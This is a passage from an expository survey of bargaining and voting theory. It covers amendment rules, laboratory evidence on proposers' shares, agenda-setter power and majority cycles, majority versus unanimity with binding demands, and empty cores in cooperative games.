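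With nine or more very patient members, the number who receive larger shares to discourage amendments is close to the square root of n. In a legislature of 51, the proposer keeps 0.269 of the total, gives seven members these larger shares of 0.054 each, gives 18 others 0.0196 each for their votes, and leaves 25 with nothing. Under a closed rule, 25 members would also get nothing, but the proposer would keep 0.51. The lottery picks one of the seven only 14% of the time, so the average delay is about six rounds.

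Very patient members lose little from that. But with δ = 0.5, Britz and Gersbach calculate that delay destroys two thirds of the surplus on average. An open rule then leaves everyone worse off, since the proposer expects 0.096 instead of 0.755 and each of the others expects 0.0047 instead of 0.0049. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a small, representative committee could use an open rule and then submit its result to the full legislature under a closed rule.

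Their calculations cover one class of simple strategies and do not rule out other stationary equilibria. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, had already found several, with payoffs that differ slightly depending on whom an amender includes.

In the laboratory, amendments have the general effect that the theory predicts. Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes a 2003 experiment in which Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer ran five-member committees under both rules. Closed-rule committees agreed without delay, usually with minimal winning coalitions. Open-rule committees took considerably longer, often formed larger coalitions, and gave proposers less. Under both rules, however, proposers took much less than the theory predicts.

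### How much human proposers take

Later closed-rule experiments have found the same shortfall. Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, pooled data from the comparable majority-rule experiments published up to 2018, with 6,580 proposals in all. The participants divided real money and played at least ten games, without being able to identify one another from one game to the next. These are average shares that proposers asked for in the first round of games six to ten, when they had some experience:

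| Members | δ | Predicted share | Observed, no discussion | Observed, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | – |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.26 | – |

Proposers took more than an equal share, but their share hardly changed with δ. In groups of three, they asked for about half the money whether delay left the total unchanged or halved it. The figure for groups of seven deserves less weight because it comes from a single study with 28 participants in groups of that size.

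Other predictions were more accurate. About 62% of proposals were for minimal winning coalitions, counting anyone offered less than 5% as excluded, and groups accepted 85% of proposals in the first round. Predicting which partner a proposer will choose is harder. In *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining*, Diermeier and Morton (2005) gave three players different numbers of votes and found that the model predicted the proposer's choice hardly better than a coin flip.

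The shares may be low because voters reject offers that the theory predicts they will accept, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that when Fréchette and Vespa varied the discount factor widely, about 90% of votes were consistent with accepting any offer worth at least as much as refusing it. But Baranski and Morton found that in groups of three and five, members with the same offer were less likely to accept it if the proposer kept more.

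Baranski and Morton also found that after a proposal failed, those who had voted against it tended to retaliate against its proposer when their turn to propose came, which stationary strategies rule out. A proposer who fails can therefore expect less than an equal chance in the next round, so he has reason to offer more in the first. They think this explains part of the gap.

Discussion before the proposal brings behaviour closer to the theory, even though players already have all the information the theory says they need. Agranov and Tergiman let members of five-person committees send private messages before anyone made a proposal. Members who wanted a place in the coalition named the lowest amount they would accept and undercut one another. The proposer then took the lowest offers, so the outcome was less equal than without communication.

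### Harder games and more equal coalitions

People may also divide more equally because they cannot work out who is in a weak position. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, using three players, majority rule and no discounting. They varied the number of rounds from one to three, and each player received a known default payment if every proposal failed.

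Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take turns, in that order, proposing how to split a dollar, with default payments of 20, 30 and 40 cents. In the last round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. In the round before, Bob would therefore offer Alice 20 cents, keep 80, and leave Carol with nothing. Carol should expect this and accept an offer of nothing in the first round, so Alice can take the whole dollar. A player who stops reasoning too early will treat Carol as strong because she has the highest default payment and makes the last proposal.

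The experimenters recruited students at Caltech and at the University of California, Irvine, and analysed players who already had experience with the games. At Caltech, proposers who sought a bare majority with the weaker partner kept on average 77% of the money in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Equal splits between the two partners made up 9%, 7% and 62% of these offers, respectively. At Irvine, where average mathematics test scores are lower, equal splits made up 12% of these offers in one-round games and as high as 90% in three-round games.

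Voters appear to start caring about equality when they can't tell how strong their position is. Inequality made offers less likely to win votes in three-round games at both universities, but had no detectable effect in one-round games. A general taste for fairness would not explain this difference, because it should affect short games as much as long ones. Agranov and colleagues calculate that, given how people voted, equal offers to the weaker partner were close to the best a proposer could do.

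When proposers shared equally, they mostly did so with only one partner. In the three-round games at Caltech where one partner was in theory weaker than the other, 77% of proposals left the third player with almost nothing.

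## Control of the agenda and the consequence of no agreement

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a member can demand something for her vote because the lottery may make her the next proposer. In many groups, though, a single party, such as a committee chair or the drafter of a treaty, decides what comes to a vote. A voter who rejects this agenda setter's proposal cannot expect to make one of her own. If the setter can propose only once, rejection leaves the voters with the reversion point, so the setter's power depends on how bad that outcome is for them.

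### One proposal on a line

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums in the United States. A school board, for example, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they reject it, a budget set by law takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer, called the setter, knows what the voters want and aims to spend as much as possible.

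Suppose budgets lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the setter wants 1. The median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side of him, wants 0.5. If all voters judge a budget by its distance from the one they like best, his vote decides the result. With a reversion point of 0.4, he accepts anything up to 0.6, because 0.6 is no further from 0.5 than 0.4 is. The setter therefore proposes 0.6. With a reversion point of 0.1 she can pass 0.9, and with 0 she can pass 1. For any reversion point r below 0.5, she gets 1 − r.

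In each case the median voter ends up exactly as well off as he would be with no agreement. The worse the reversion point is for him, the more he will accept to avoid it.

If the reversion point is already between the median and the setter, say at 0.8, she can't gain anything, because a majority would reject a higher budget and she has no reason to propose a lower one. The budget stays at 0.8 even though most voters would prefer 0.5, because only she can put a budget to a vote.

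Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd conclusion that voters may be better off if officials can spend some money without asking them. In the example, a board that can spend 0.4 without approval ends up spending 0.6, while a board that needs approval for everything ends up spending 1. For the same reason, they doubted that "zero-base" budgeting, which Congress was then considering, would restrain spending. If most legislators consider a programme essential, a reversion point of zero lets the agency ask for more.

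Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test of their model, but had not yet run it when they published the model. In Oregon, school districts could spend a certain amount without a vote, and that amount depended on what each district had spent in 1916. If the model is right, the districts with the lowest limits should have the highest budgets, other things being equal.

### Majority cycles

On a line, a majority prefers the median voter's favourite policy to every other policy. Other sets of options may have no such winner. The following example, from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, has four plans, three voters, and a setter who does not vote:

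| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z | W | X | Y |
| B | X | Y | Z | W |
| C | Y | Z | W | X |
| Setter | W | X | Y | Z |

Voters A and B prefer plan X to plan Y, B and C prefer Y to plan Z, and A and C prefer Z to X. Economists call this a majority cycle. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but whichever plan the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

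The setter can use the cycle to get her favourite plan, W. Suppose Z is the reversion point. She proposes Y, which passes with the votes of B and C, then X, which passes with A and B, and finally W, which passes with A and C. All three voters prefer Z to W.

Cycles are hard to avoid when policies vary in more than one dimension. In 1967, Charles Plott worked out how symmetric voters' preferences must be for some policy to survive every majority vote. Suppose an odd number of voters each prefer policies closer to their own favourite, and no two share a favourite. The surviving policy must then be one voter's favourite, and the other voters must form pairs whose favourites lie in exactly opposite directions from it. With three voters, all three favourites must lie on one straight line. If one of them moves slightly off the line, every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy.

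Three hypothetical towns, A, B and C, are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 10 km. Each wants a new hospital as close as possible, and the current plan puts it in the middle, 5.8 km from each town. The mirror image of this site across the line through A and B is as far from those two towns as the original site is, so A and B will vote for a site just short of the mirror image, which is slightly closer to both. B and C will then vote for a similar move across their line, and C and A for one across theirs. After two rounds of these three moves, the hospital is about 30 km from where it started and between 25 and 35 km from each town.

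Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when no policy in such a space survives every majority vote, a suitable sequence of votes can lead from any policy to almost any other. A setter could therefore move a group this far with the right sequence of proposals, but the theorem does not imply that groups drift this far without a setter.

McKelvey assumed that voters are sincere and short-sighted, meaning they compare only the two options in front of them and vote as if no other vote will follow. If the towns could foresee the sixth move, they would have good reason to reject the first.

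### Voters who look ahead

In the example with four plans, suppose the setter announces that she will propose Y, then X, then W, and the voters think ahead. In the last vote, W would beat X but lose to Y, so choosing X in the second vote means ending up with W. B and C prefer Y to W, so they vote to keep Y, and the group ends up with Y.

She does better by announcing X first and then Y. X would beat Y in the last vote, but Z would lose to Y, so the first vote is in effect a choice between X and Y, and A and B choose X. No sequence announced in advance will get her W. Ali and colleagues attribute the general limit to Shepsle and Weingast, who showed in 1984 that a setter who announces the sequence in advance can't reach a policy that the reversion point "covers". Here the reversion point, Z, covers W because a majority prefers Z to W, and any plan that beats Z also beats W.

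This result seemed to show that voters could protect themselves by thinking ahead. Ali and colleagues found that this protection depends on making the setter announce her proposals in advance. In their model, she chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote and can't commit to future proposals. Any plan that passes becomes the reversion point for the next round. Everyone knows the number of rounds, and only the plan left after the last one takes effect. Voters look ahead and vote as if their own vote were decisive.

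With three rounds, she gets W. The reasoning runs backward from the last round, where she would pass Y if the current plan were Z, X if it were Y, and W if it were X. So with two rounds left, she would get X starting from Z and W starting from Y. In the first round she proposes Y. If the voters accept, they will end up with W, and if they refuse, with X. A and C prefer W to X, so Y passes. All three would rather keep Z, but refusing Y only keeps Z until the next round.

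The general theorem is that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if, for each other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues call problems that meet this condition manipulable.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, an earlier version of the article, show how common they are:

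- On a line, the condition fails unless the setter and the median voter want the same thing. She and a majority can't both gain by moving away from a policy that lies between their favourites. In the budget example, a reversion point of 0.1 gets her 0.9 however many rounds she has.
- In two dimensions, it fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' favourites.
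- With three or more dimensions and voters who judge by distance, it almost always holds. The voters may even want nearly the same thing while the setter wants something far away.
- If the setter can add payments between the parties to her proposals, it holds for any problem, and under any decision rule that gives no voter a veto.

Payments also make the process quick, because she can take everything from at least one voter in each round. With nine voters, she needs three rounds under simple majority rule and nine rounds if eight voters must consent. This calculation assumes that voters who are indifferent between the same two outcomes always break the tie the same way.

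Ali and colleagues support their model with evidence that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings show that control over procedure is valuable, but many other models would predict the same.

### When an agreement becomes the next reversion point

The result also depends on whether there is a deadline. Many agreements, such as pension laws, are never final and stay in force until the parties replace them. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2011) studied a permanent agenda setter who can reopen any decision and who, after each round, has a high probability of getting another chance to do so. They found that she gets less than she would if the first decision were final.

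The 2010 version of their article explains why with an example. A, B and C are dividing $10 in whole dollars by majority vote, and only A can make proposals. The reversion point gives them 3, 3 and 4, and an indifferent member votes yes. If the first decision were final, A would offer B 3, keep 7 and leave C with nothing. But if A can reopen the matter, B would risk its $3 by accepting, because C would then have nothing to lose and A could use C's vote to take B's share as well. To protect its own share, B therefore refuses any proposal that leaves C with less than 3, and they settle on 4, 3 and 3.

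A deadline would remove this protection. Suppose everyone knows there will be exactly two rounds. If the first proposal fails, A will use the second round to keep $7, give B $3 and leave C with nothing. C therefore gains nothing by refusing in the first round, and A can take the whole $10 with C's vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter would prefer a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or unlimited rounds, and would benefit from inventing an excuse for a deadline.

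Diermeier and Fong's result holds only for indivisible units, such as whole dollars, and for equilibria in which nobody randomises. They mention other equilibria in which the setter randomises and eventually gets everything, but argue that these disappear if members can vote on whether to discuss the matter at all.

*On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), a draft of Kalandrakis's *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004), studies bargaining in which the proposer can change from one period to the next. Three risk-neutral players divide a new dollar in every period. A lottery picks the proposer, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. If it fails, the players divide the dollar as they did in the previous period. Kalandrakis looked for equilibria in which behaviour depends only on that previous division.

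In the equilibrium he found, the player the lottery picks to propose in each period eventually takes the whole dollar, whatever the players' patience and the initial division. Suppose the last division gave A and B half each and C nothing. If A or B proposes, C will vote to give the proposer everything, since C has nothing to lose. If C proposes, two players still share the dollar. Once one player has taken it all, the other two have a reversion payoff of zero, so the next proposer can get a vote without offering anything in return. The players reach this point after at most 2.5 periods on average.

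Kalandrakis also explains why a player may vote for a smaller share than she has now. If the proposal leaves someone else with nothing, she can win that person's vote without giving up any of her own share when it is her turn to propose. Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zápal (2022), in the survey *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining*, call this pattern, in which each proposer eventually takes everything, a "rotating dictator" equilibrium. With a fixed reversion point of zero, a patient proposer in a group of three keeps only two thirds. Under the rotating dictator, each player still averages a third over the long run, which is enough for someone who is indifferent to risk but not for someone who needs a steady income.

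The result is different when the choice is a policy on a line. Kalandrakis cites a 1996 article in which Baron, using the same rules, found that decisions converge to the median voter's preferred policy. With such a policy, the proposer can't single out one member to lose so that everyone else gains.

These models assume that each player's preferences do not change. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016) shows that when preferences do change over time, players disagree more often with an evolving reversion point than with a fixed one, and that under some conditions negotiations reach complete gridlock. A party may refuse a change that would suit it today because it might need the other side's consent to undo it later.

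### Choosing the rules of a negotiation

A voter can gain more from the right to make a rival proposal than from the right to reject the setter's. In the budget example, a single voter who could put 0.5 to a vote against the setter's 0.9 would win. On issues that produce cycles, however, sharing the right to propose may only shift power to someone else. Ali and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which different legislators propose in turn and the last proposer is effectively a dictator. A group with a fixed deadline should therefore not let anyone know in advance that they will propose last.

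Amendments help only if someone other than the setter can write them. The theorem of Ali and colleagues also holds under an open rule if the setter controls every proposal, whether the setter is a chair, a mediator or a language model drafting the text. Britz and Gersbach calculated that letting everyone amend causes delay. Romer and Rosenthal add that open competition between proposals may never produce a decision, while a controlled agenda always does.

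The number of issues negotiated at once also matters. Fearon recommended side payments and links between issues to help two states settle a dispute over something they can't divide. Under majority rule with a single agenda setter, the same methods can let the agenda setter take everything, so voters have reason to insist on deciding each issue separately.

A harsh reversion point, such as a government shutdown, gives everyone a reason to agree, but it also makes those who can't propose accept worse terms. Kalandrakis suggests that legislatures often negotiate budgets from a fixed reversion point because a moving one leads to extreme divisions of money. However, many legislatures fix it at zero spending, which gives the most power to an agenda setter who wants a large budget. A fixed formula close to what most members would accept avoids both problems. It is especially useful when one party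 has a veto. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* shows that if each division of money stays in force until the next agreement, the party with the veto eventually gets almost everything, however patient the others are.

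## Majority rule against unanimity

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which decision rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing which side of future disputes she would be on. *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) describes Buchanan and Tullock's answer as a trade-off between two kinds of cost.

External costs are the losses a person can expect from group decisions that go against her interests. They are highest if any single member can decide for the group, and zero under unanimity, because each member can veto whatever would harm her. Decision costs are the time and other resources that members use to reach agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expected these to rise with the number of members who must agree. Under unanimity, every member can become a holdout, someone who withholds consent to get a larger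 share. A sensible person would choose the rule with the lowest total of the two costs, and that rule may be different for routine spending than for a change to the constitution.

If reaching agreement took no time or effort, unanimity would be the best rule. The economist Guttman objected in 1998 that unanimity would still block projects that greatly benefit most people but slightly harm a few. Miller and Vanberg answer that the majority could compensate those few out of its gains, so some version of the project could win everyone's consent. The members would then have to agree on the compensation, and the time and effort this takes are part of what economists call decision costs.

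### Five parties under three rules

Suppose five parties are dividing a surplus of 100 under the closed rule of Baron and Ferejohn's model, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Each party expects 20 before a lottery picks the proposer, so it will accept 18 now rather than wait for the next round.

| Consents needed | Proposer keeps | Partners paid 18 each | Parties left with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
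| 3 of 5 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

The parties left with nothing are no worse off than at the reversion point. But suppose the majority could also charge each of them 10 towards the project. If three parties had to consent, the proposer would keep 84, the two partners would still get 18 each, and the two excluded parties would lose 10 each. Their loss is an external cost, which they would refuse to bear under unanimity.

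The model produces no decision costs, because the parties agree in the first round under all three rules. Each party also expects 20 before the lottery under every rule, so a risk-neutral party has no reason to prefer one. A theorist has to add something to the model to explain why unanimity might be slow.

### Demands that may bind

Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, add the ability to make a commitment before the talks. Each round has four steps:

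1. Every party announces the smallest share it will accept.
2. Each announcement binds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and everyone sees which ones bind.
3. A lottery picks a proposer, who names a division.
4. The parties vote, and a party whose announcement binds must reject anything less. If the proposal fails, the surplus shrinks and the parties make new announcements.

The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1956 that a government can strengthen its position by making public statements that make concessions unacceptable at home, or by sending delegates whose instructions allow only certain terms. These commitments sometimes fail. In an example from Miettinen and Vanberg, a country insists that climate obligations be proportional to emissions per head. New evidence then shows that its own emissions are higher than expected. Its negotiators can no longer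 defend their original position, so they are free to accept less.

Suppose three parties are dividing 110 by unanimity, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. In one stationary equilibrium, each demands 50, and waiting for the next round is worth 30 to each. If two demands bind, the parties need 50 + 50 + 30 = 130, which is more than they have. They can therefore agree only when at most one demand binds, which happens in half the rounds. On average, they lose 10 of the 110 to delay.

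A party gains nothing by demanding less or more than 50. To make a deal possible when one other demand binds, she would have to cut her own to 110 − 50 − 30 = 30. She can already get the equivalent of 30 by waiting, so she would give up her chance of 50 without gaining anything. Demanding more than 50 would not help because the other two will not accept less than 30 each, which leaves her at most 50.

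Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under unanimity an inefficient equilibrium of this kind always exists. An efficient one, in which the parties agree at once, may not. With three parties, each would have to demand exactly a third. If one demand then fails to bind, the proposer pays that party only what waiting is worth to it and keeps the difference. A responder can try to capture this difference by adding it to her own demand. If her demand binds, she gains when at least one other demand fails and someone else is the proposer. She loses the same amount if both other demands bind, because the three demands then exceed the surplus. The higher demand pays if

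(2/3)(1 − ρ²) > ρ², which means ρ < √(2/5), or about 0.63.

Below this value, every stationary equilibrium involves delay. With n parties, an efficient equilibrium exists only if

ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

For two parties the threshold is 1/3, so this failure does not require a third party. Vincent Crawford had already shown in 1982 that two parties may make incompatible commitments. But the threshold rises quickly with the number of parties. The last two columns of this table describe the most aggressive equilibrium for ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9:

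| Parties | Lowest ρ for an efficient equilibrium | Chance of agreement in each round | Surplus left after delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 19% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1% | 10% |

A high ρ makes an efficient equilibrium possible because a greedy demand is then more likely to prevent a deal. But the aggressive equilibrium still exists, and its delays get longer as ρ rises.

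Even if parties avoid the worst equilibrium, the best one also gets worse as the group grows. An earlier version of the model, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), shows this for the case where the proposer's own demand never binds. With ρ = 0.8, five parties can agree at once. Six parties need at least one of the five responders' demands to fail, which happens in 67% of rounds. Ten parties need at least five of nine to fail, which happens in 2%. In a larger group, somebody's demand is more likely to fail, which tempts every party to ask for more.

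### Competition for a place in the coalition

Miettinen and Vanberg find that the delay disappears under every rule short of unanimity, even one that requires the consent of all parties but one. In every stationary equilibrium under these rules, the parties agree at once, and no party demands more than it would expect to get by waiting.

Suppose the three parties dividing 110 decide by majority and each still demands 50. A proposer who faces two binding demands needs only one partner and has no reason to prefer either. If one had asked for 49, the proposer would certainly have chosen her. The other then has a reason to ask for 48, and the undercutting continues until nobody demands more than waiting is worth to them. When four of five parties must consent, the proposer can leave out only one, but each party still has a reason not to make the highest demand. Miettinen and Vanberg cite a 2018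 experiment by Miller, Montero and Vanberg as evidence that proposers do leave out the members who need the largest shares to agree.

The result assumes that delay is always wasteful. If the surplus can grow, majority rule may lead a group to settle too early, as Eraslan and Merlo showed in 2002. Suppose three parties can divide 70 now or 100 next year, with δ = 0.9. Each expects a third of the 100, which is worth 30 today. Under majority rule, the proposer can win one vote by offering 30 and keep 40, so she settles now. The group gets 70, although waiting was worth 90. Under unanimity, she would have to give the other two 60 and keep 10, so she waits.

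The time between rounds also affects how badly unanimity performs. If rounds are very close together, few demands fail between the announcement and the vote, so a greedy demand rarely benefits the party making it and an efficient equilibrium always exists. Inefficient equilibria also exist, and in the most aggressive one the parties lose almost everything. More frequent meetings therefore help only if the parties expect one another to make moderate demands.

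Another change is to have the parties announce their demands in turn. Hang and Wen blame the inefficiency on timing frictions, not on unanimity itself. In their model, later players do not try to demand more than waiting is worth, even if the players differ in patience and power to commit. Miettinen and Vanberg found a smaller benefit. In their earlier model with three parties, an efficient equilibrium still requires ρ to be at least 0.47 when the parties announce in turn, compared with 0.5 when they all announce at once.

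### Committees in the laboratory

If people vote the same way under both rules, proposals will fail more often under unanimity because they need more votes. But the rule may change how people vote. Under unanimity, someone may accept a poor offer to avoid being the one who blocks the deal. Buchanan and Tullock, by contrast, expected a veto to make people tougher.

Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 students at Oxford in groups of three. All three members proposed a division of £20 and voted on every proposal. The computer then picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10%. The students played 15 times, in new groups each time, and each student played under only one of the two rules.

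The groups passed 87% of first-round proposals under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of this gap came from how individuals voted. Under both rules, students accepted about 90% of offers above 31% of the money. At about 30%, where a responder should in theory be indifferent, they rejected 48% of offers under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that students rejected fewer of these offers under majority rule because they risked getting nothing in the next proposal, while under unanimity the next proposer would still need their votes.

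Refusing did not earn the holdouts much. In 22 cases under unanimity, a student voted against a proposal that the computer then picked. These students had refused a share of 28% on average, and they were offered 32% in the second round. But the money had shrunk by a tenth, so 32% of what remained was about 29% of the original sum.

Unanimity did protect the weaker members. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each student at least 30%, while 78% of majority-rule proposals in the last ten games gave one student nothing.

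Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the comparison with 101 participants in groups of three and seven. A failed proposal now cost half the money. The groups passed these shares of first-round proposals:

| Decision rule | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

The gap between the rules was 8 percentage points in groups of seven, compared with 14 in the smaller groups. Buchanan and Tullock had also conjectured the opposite, that a stricter rule would add more to decision costs in larger groups. The effect of unanimity was less certain than that of group size, and was significant only at the 10% level when Miller and Vanberg allowed for differences between the eight laboratory sessions.

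According to the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, the published version of this study, from 2015, found that group size made no difference to delay under unanimity. The 2014 figures show a drop of 7 points, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the effect may be small or absent. Neither possibility fits the steep decline in the model with binding demands, but the experiment doesn't test that model directly because participants couldn't commit to anything in advance.

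Groups of three passed proposals at about the same rate whether a failure cost 10% of the money or 50%. The cost of delay did matter when only one member had a veto. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) found more delay in three-person committees with one such member than in those without a veto, especially when delay cost little. Most of the delay in committees with a veto occurred because proposers who didn't hold it could not get their first offers passed.

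The difference between the rules is smaller when members can talk. According to the same survey, Agranov and Tergiman (2019) found that free discussion before the proposal greatly reduced delay under unanimity. Members mostly wrote to the whole group about fairness and equality, whereas under majority rule they privately undercut one another. This may have given them a shared expectation about the division, which the theory of unanimous bargaining does not provide.

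The benefit depends on time spent talking doing little harm. Merkel and Vanberg (2020) ran an experiment in which every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Unanimity led to longer discussions and more breakdowns than majority rule, particularly when members had unequal reversion payoffs. Britz and Gersbach calculated that majority rule can also become slow if members may amend proposals.

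Groups that can choose their own rule seem to recognise the trade-off. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and external costs were low. Less restrictive rules also led to higher group profits.

### Vetoes in the European Union

The European Union uses both kinds of rule. The Council of Ministers, where national governments vote, passes many laws by qualified majority, which usually means 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. It requires unanimity in sensitive areas such as taxation and foreign policy. In January 2019 the European Commission complained that unanimity had for years blocked important proposals on growth, competitiveness and fair taxation.

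Miettinen and Vanberg write that EU decisions in sensitive areas have stalled since ten countries joined in 2004, and they consider this consistent with their model. Under their formula, with the present 27 members, an efficient equilibrium exists only if commitments bind at least 97% of the time. They see the same pattern in the World Trade Organization, which decides by consensus and whose Doha round of trade talks failed after its membership grew.

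This is weak evidence about the decision rule. Governments keep their vetoes on the subjects where they most fear being outvoted, and those subjects might take years under any rule. New members also bring new interests, which can slow a group down even if nobody holds out. A fair comparison would match proposals of similar difficulty and include those still pending, because a study of only completed laws would leave out the proposals that a veto had blocked.

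Few governments want to give up the veto. In a confidential survey of diplomatic sources by Koenig (2020), only six member states supported wider use of qualified majority voting. Miettinen and Vanberg therefore suggest requiring the consent of all members but one. In their model, this removes the delay entirely and exposes governments to much smaller external costs than the present qualified majority does. But a government that regularly wants something different from the rest could be left out every time.

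### Which failures belong to which rule

Delay occurs mainly under unanimity, both in the model with binding demands and in laboratory experiments. Breakdown also occurs mainly under unanimity, when talks can collapse while the parties are still holding out. Majority rule can waste part of the surplus in other ways, by allowing long chains of amendments or by letting the parties settle before the surplus has grown.

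Majority rule lets a majority harm the parties it excludes, although neither rule protects outsiders who have no vote. Majority rule is also unstable, because the losers can always win over one of the winners. Under unanimity, an efficient division is stable, because any change would make at least one member worse off, and that member can refuse it.

Indeterminacy affects both rules when members remember what others did, but unanimity requires much less patience to produce it.

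## When no division satisfies every coalition

Agreements can be unstable even where nobody votes, if some of the parties can earn enough without the others. A division of v(N), the total that the grand coalition N can secure, is in the core if the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S), the total they can secure on their own. If the core is empty, no division is stable, because at least one coalition could always earn more by leaving.

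With two parties, the core is never empty if they gain by cooperating. The only smaller coalitions are the single parties, so a division only has to give each party at least its reversion point. A surplus means there is enough to do this. In the house sale, every price from $300,000 to $340,000 is in the core.

### Three pairs and one pie

Suppose three parties can earn 1 together, any two of them can earn a, and each earns nothing alone. A division x₁, x₂, x₃ is in the core only if

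x₁ + x₂ ≥ a, x₁ + x₃ ≥ a and x₂ + x₃ ≥ a.

Each share appears in two of the three conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3a. The shares add up to 1, so all three conditions can hold only if a is at most 2/3. Equal thirds are then in the core, which is empty for any larger a. For example, if a = 0.8, the three pairs' totals must add up to at least 2.4, but they add up to only 2.

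Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, uses this example to show that gains from cooperation are not enough to make an agreement stable. When a is between 2/3 and 1, all three parties together earn more than any pair, but no division of the total satisfies all three pairs.

The same reasoning works for any problem in which the parties can divide money freely. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition, which uses balanced collections. A balanced collection is a set of coalitions, each with a weight, such that the weights of the coalitions containing any given party add up to one. A coalition's weight can stand for the share of effort each member puts into it. In the example, each party belongs to two pairs and can give half its effort to each, so the three pairs with weights of 1/2 are a balanced collection.

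The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if, for every balanced collection,

v(N) ≥ the sum of weight × v(S) over the coalitions in the collection.

For the three pairs, this means 1 ≥ 3 × a/2, which is again a ≤ 2/3. The core is therefore empty exactly when the parties would earn more on paper by spreading their effort over smaller coalitions than by all working together. The addition above proves that the inequalities hold whenever a core division exists, because multiplying each coalition's condition by its weight and adding the results counts every party's share exactly once. Proving the converse, that a core division exists whenever all these inequalities hold, is harder.

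The three firms with warehouses pass the test, because half the sum of what their pairs earn is $60 million, below the $90 million that all three earn together. With three parties who never lose by merging, this is the only inequality to check. Larger groups have many more inequalities, which makes the core hard to compute.

### A majority that can seize everything

Ray shows that when the parties are interchangeable, the core is non-empty if and only if no coalition can earn more per member than the whole group does.

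Suppose n parties, an odd number, have a pie of size 1. Any bare majority can seize all of it, but the seizure destroys a fraction c. Under equal shares, the (n + 1)/2 members of a bare majority already hold (n + 1)/(2n) of the pie. They gain nothing by seizing the rest if 1 − c is no more than that, which means

c ≥ (n − 1)/(2n).

If equal shares fail this test, every other division fails too. The required cost is 1/3 of the pie for three parties, 0.4 for five and 0.495 for 101, and it approaches 1/2 as the group grows. Under equal shares, two parties out of three already have two thirds of the pie, so they can gain only the remaining third. In a large group, a bare majority has only slightly more than half, so it can gain almost half.

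A stricter decision rule lowers the cost needed to make the core non-empty. If q of the n parties must act together, c has to be at least 1 − q/n, which is 0.2 for four parties out of five and zero under unanimity. If a single party has a veto, the core is non-empty for any value of c, because nobody can upset a division that gives that party everything.

### Three firms against the Coase theorem

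The Coase theorem, the usual name for Coase's argument of 1960, implies an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a counterexample. Factories A and B emit pollution that raises the costs of C, a laundry. If the factories are not liable for the damage, the firms earn these profits in each period:

| Firms that cooperate | Their joint profit | Gain over acting separately |
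|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 for A, $8,000 for B, $24,000 for C | – |
| A and B | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The efficient plan is for both factories to close and C to compensate them. But each pair can gain $4,000 on its own, out of the $5,000 that all three can gain together, so a is 0.8 and the core is empty. The three-way agreement would have to be worth at least $41,000 to satisfy every pair.

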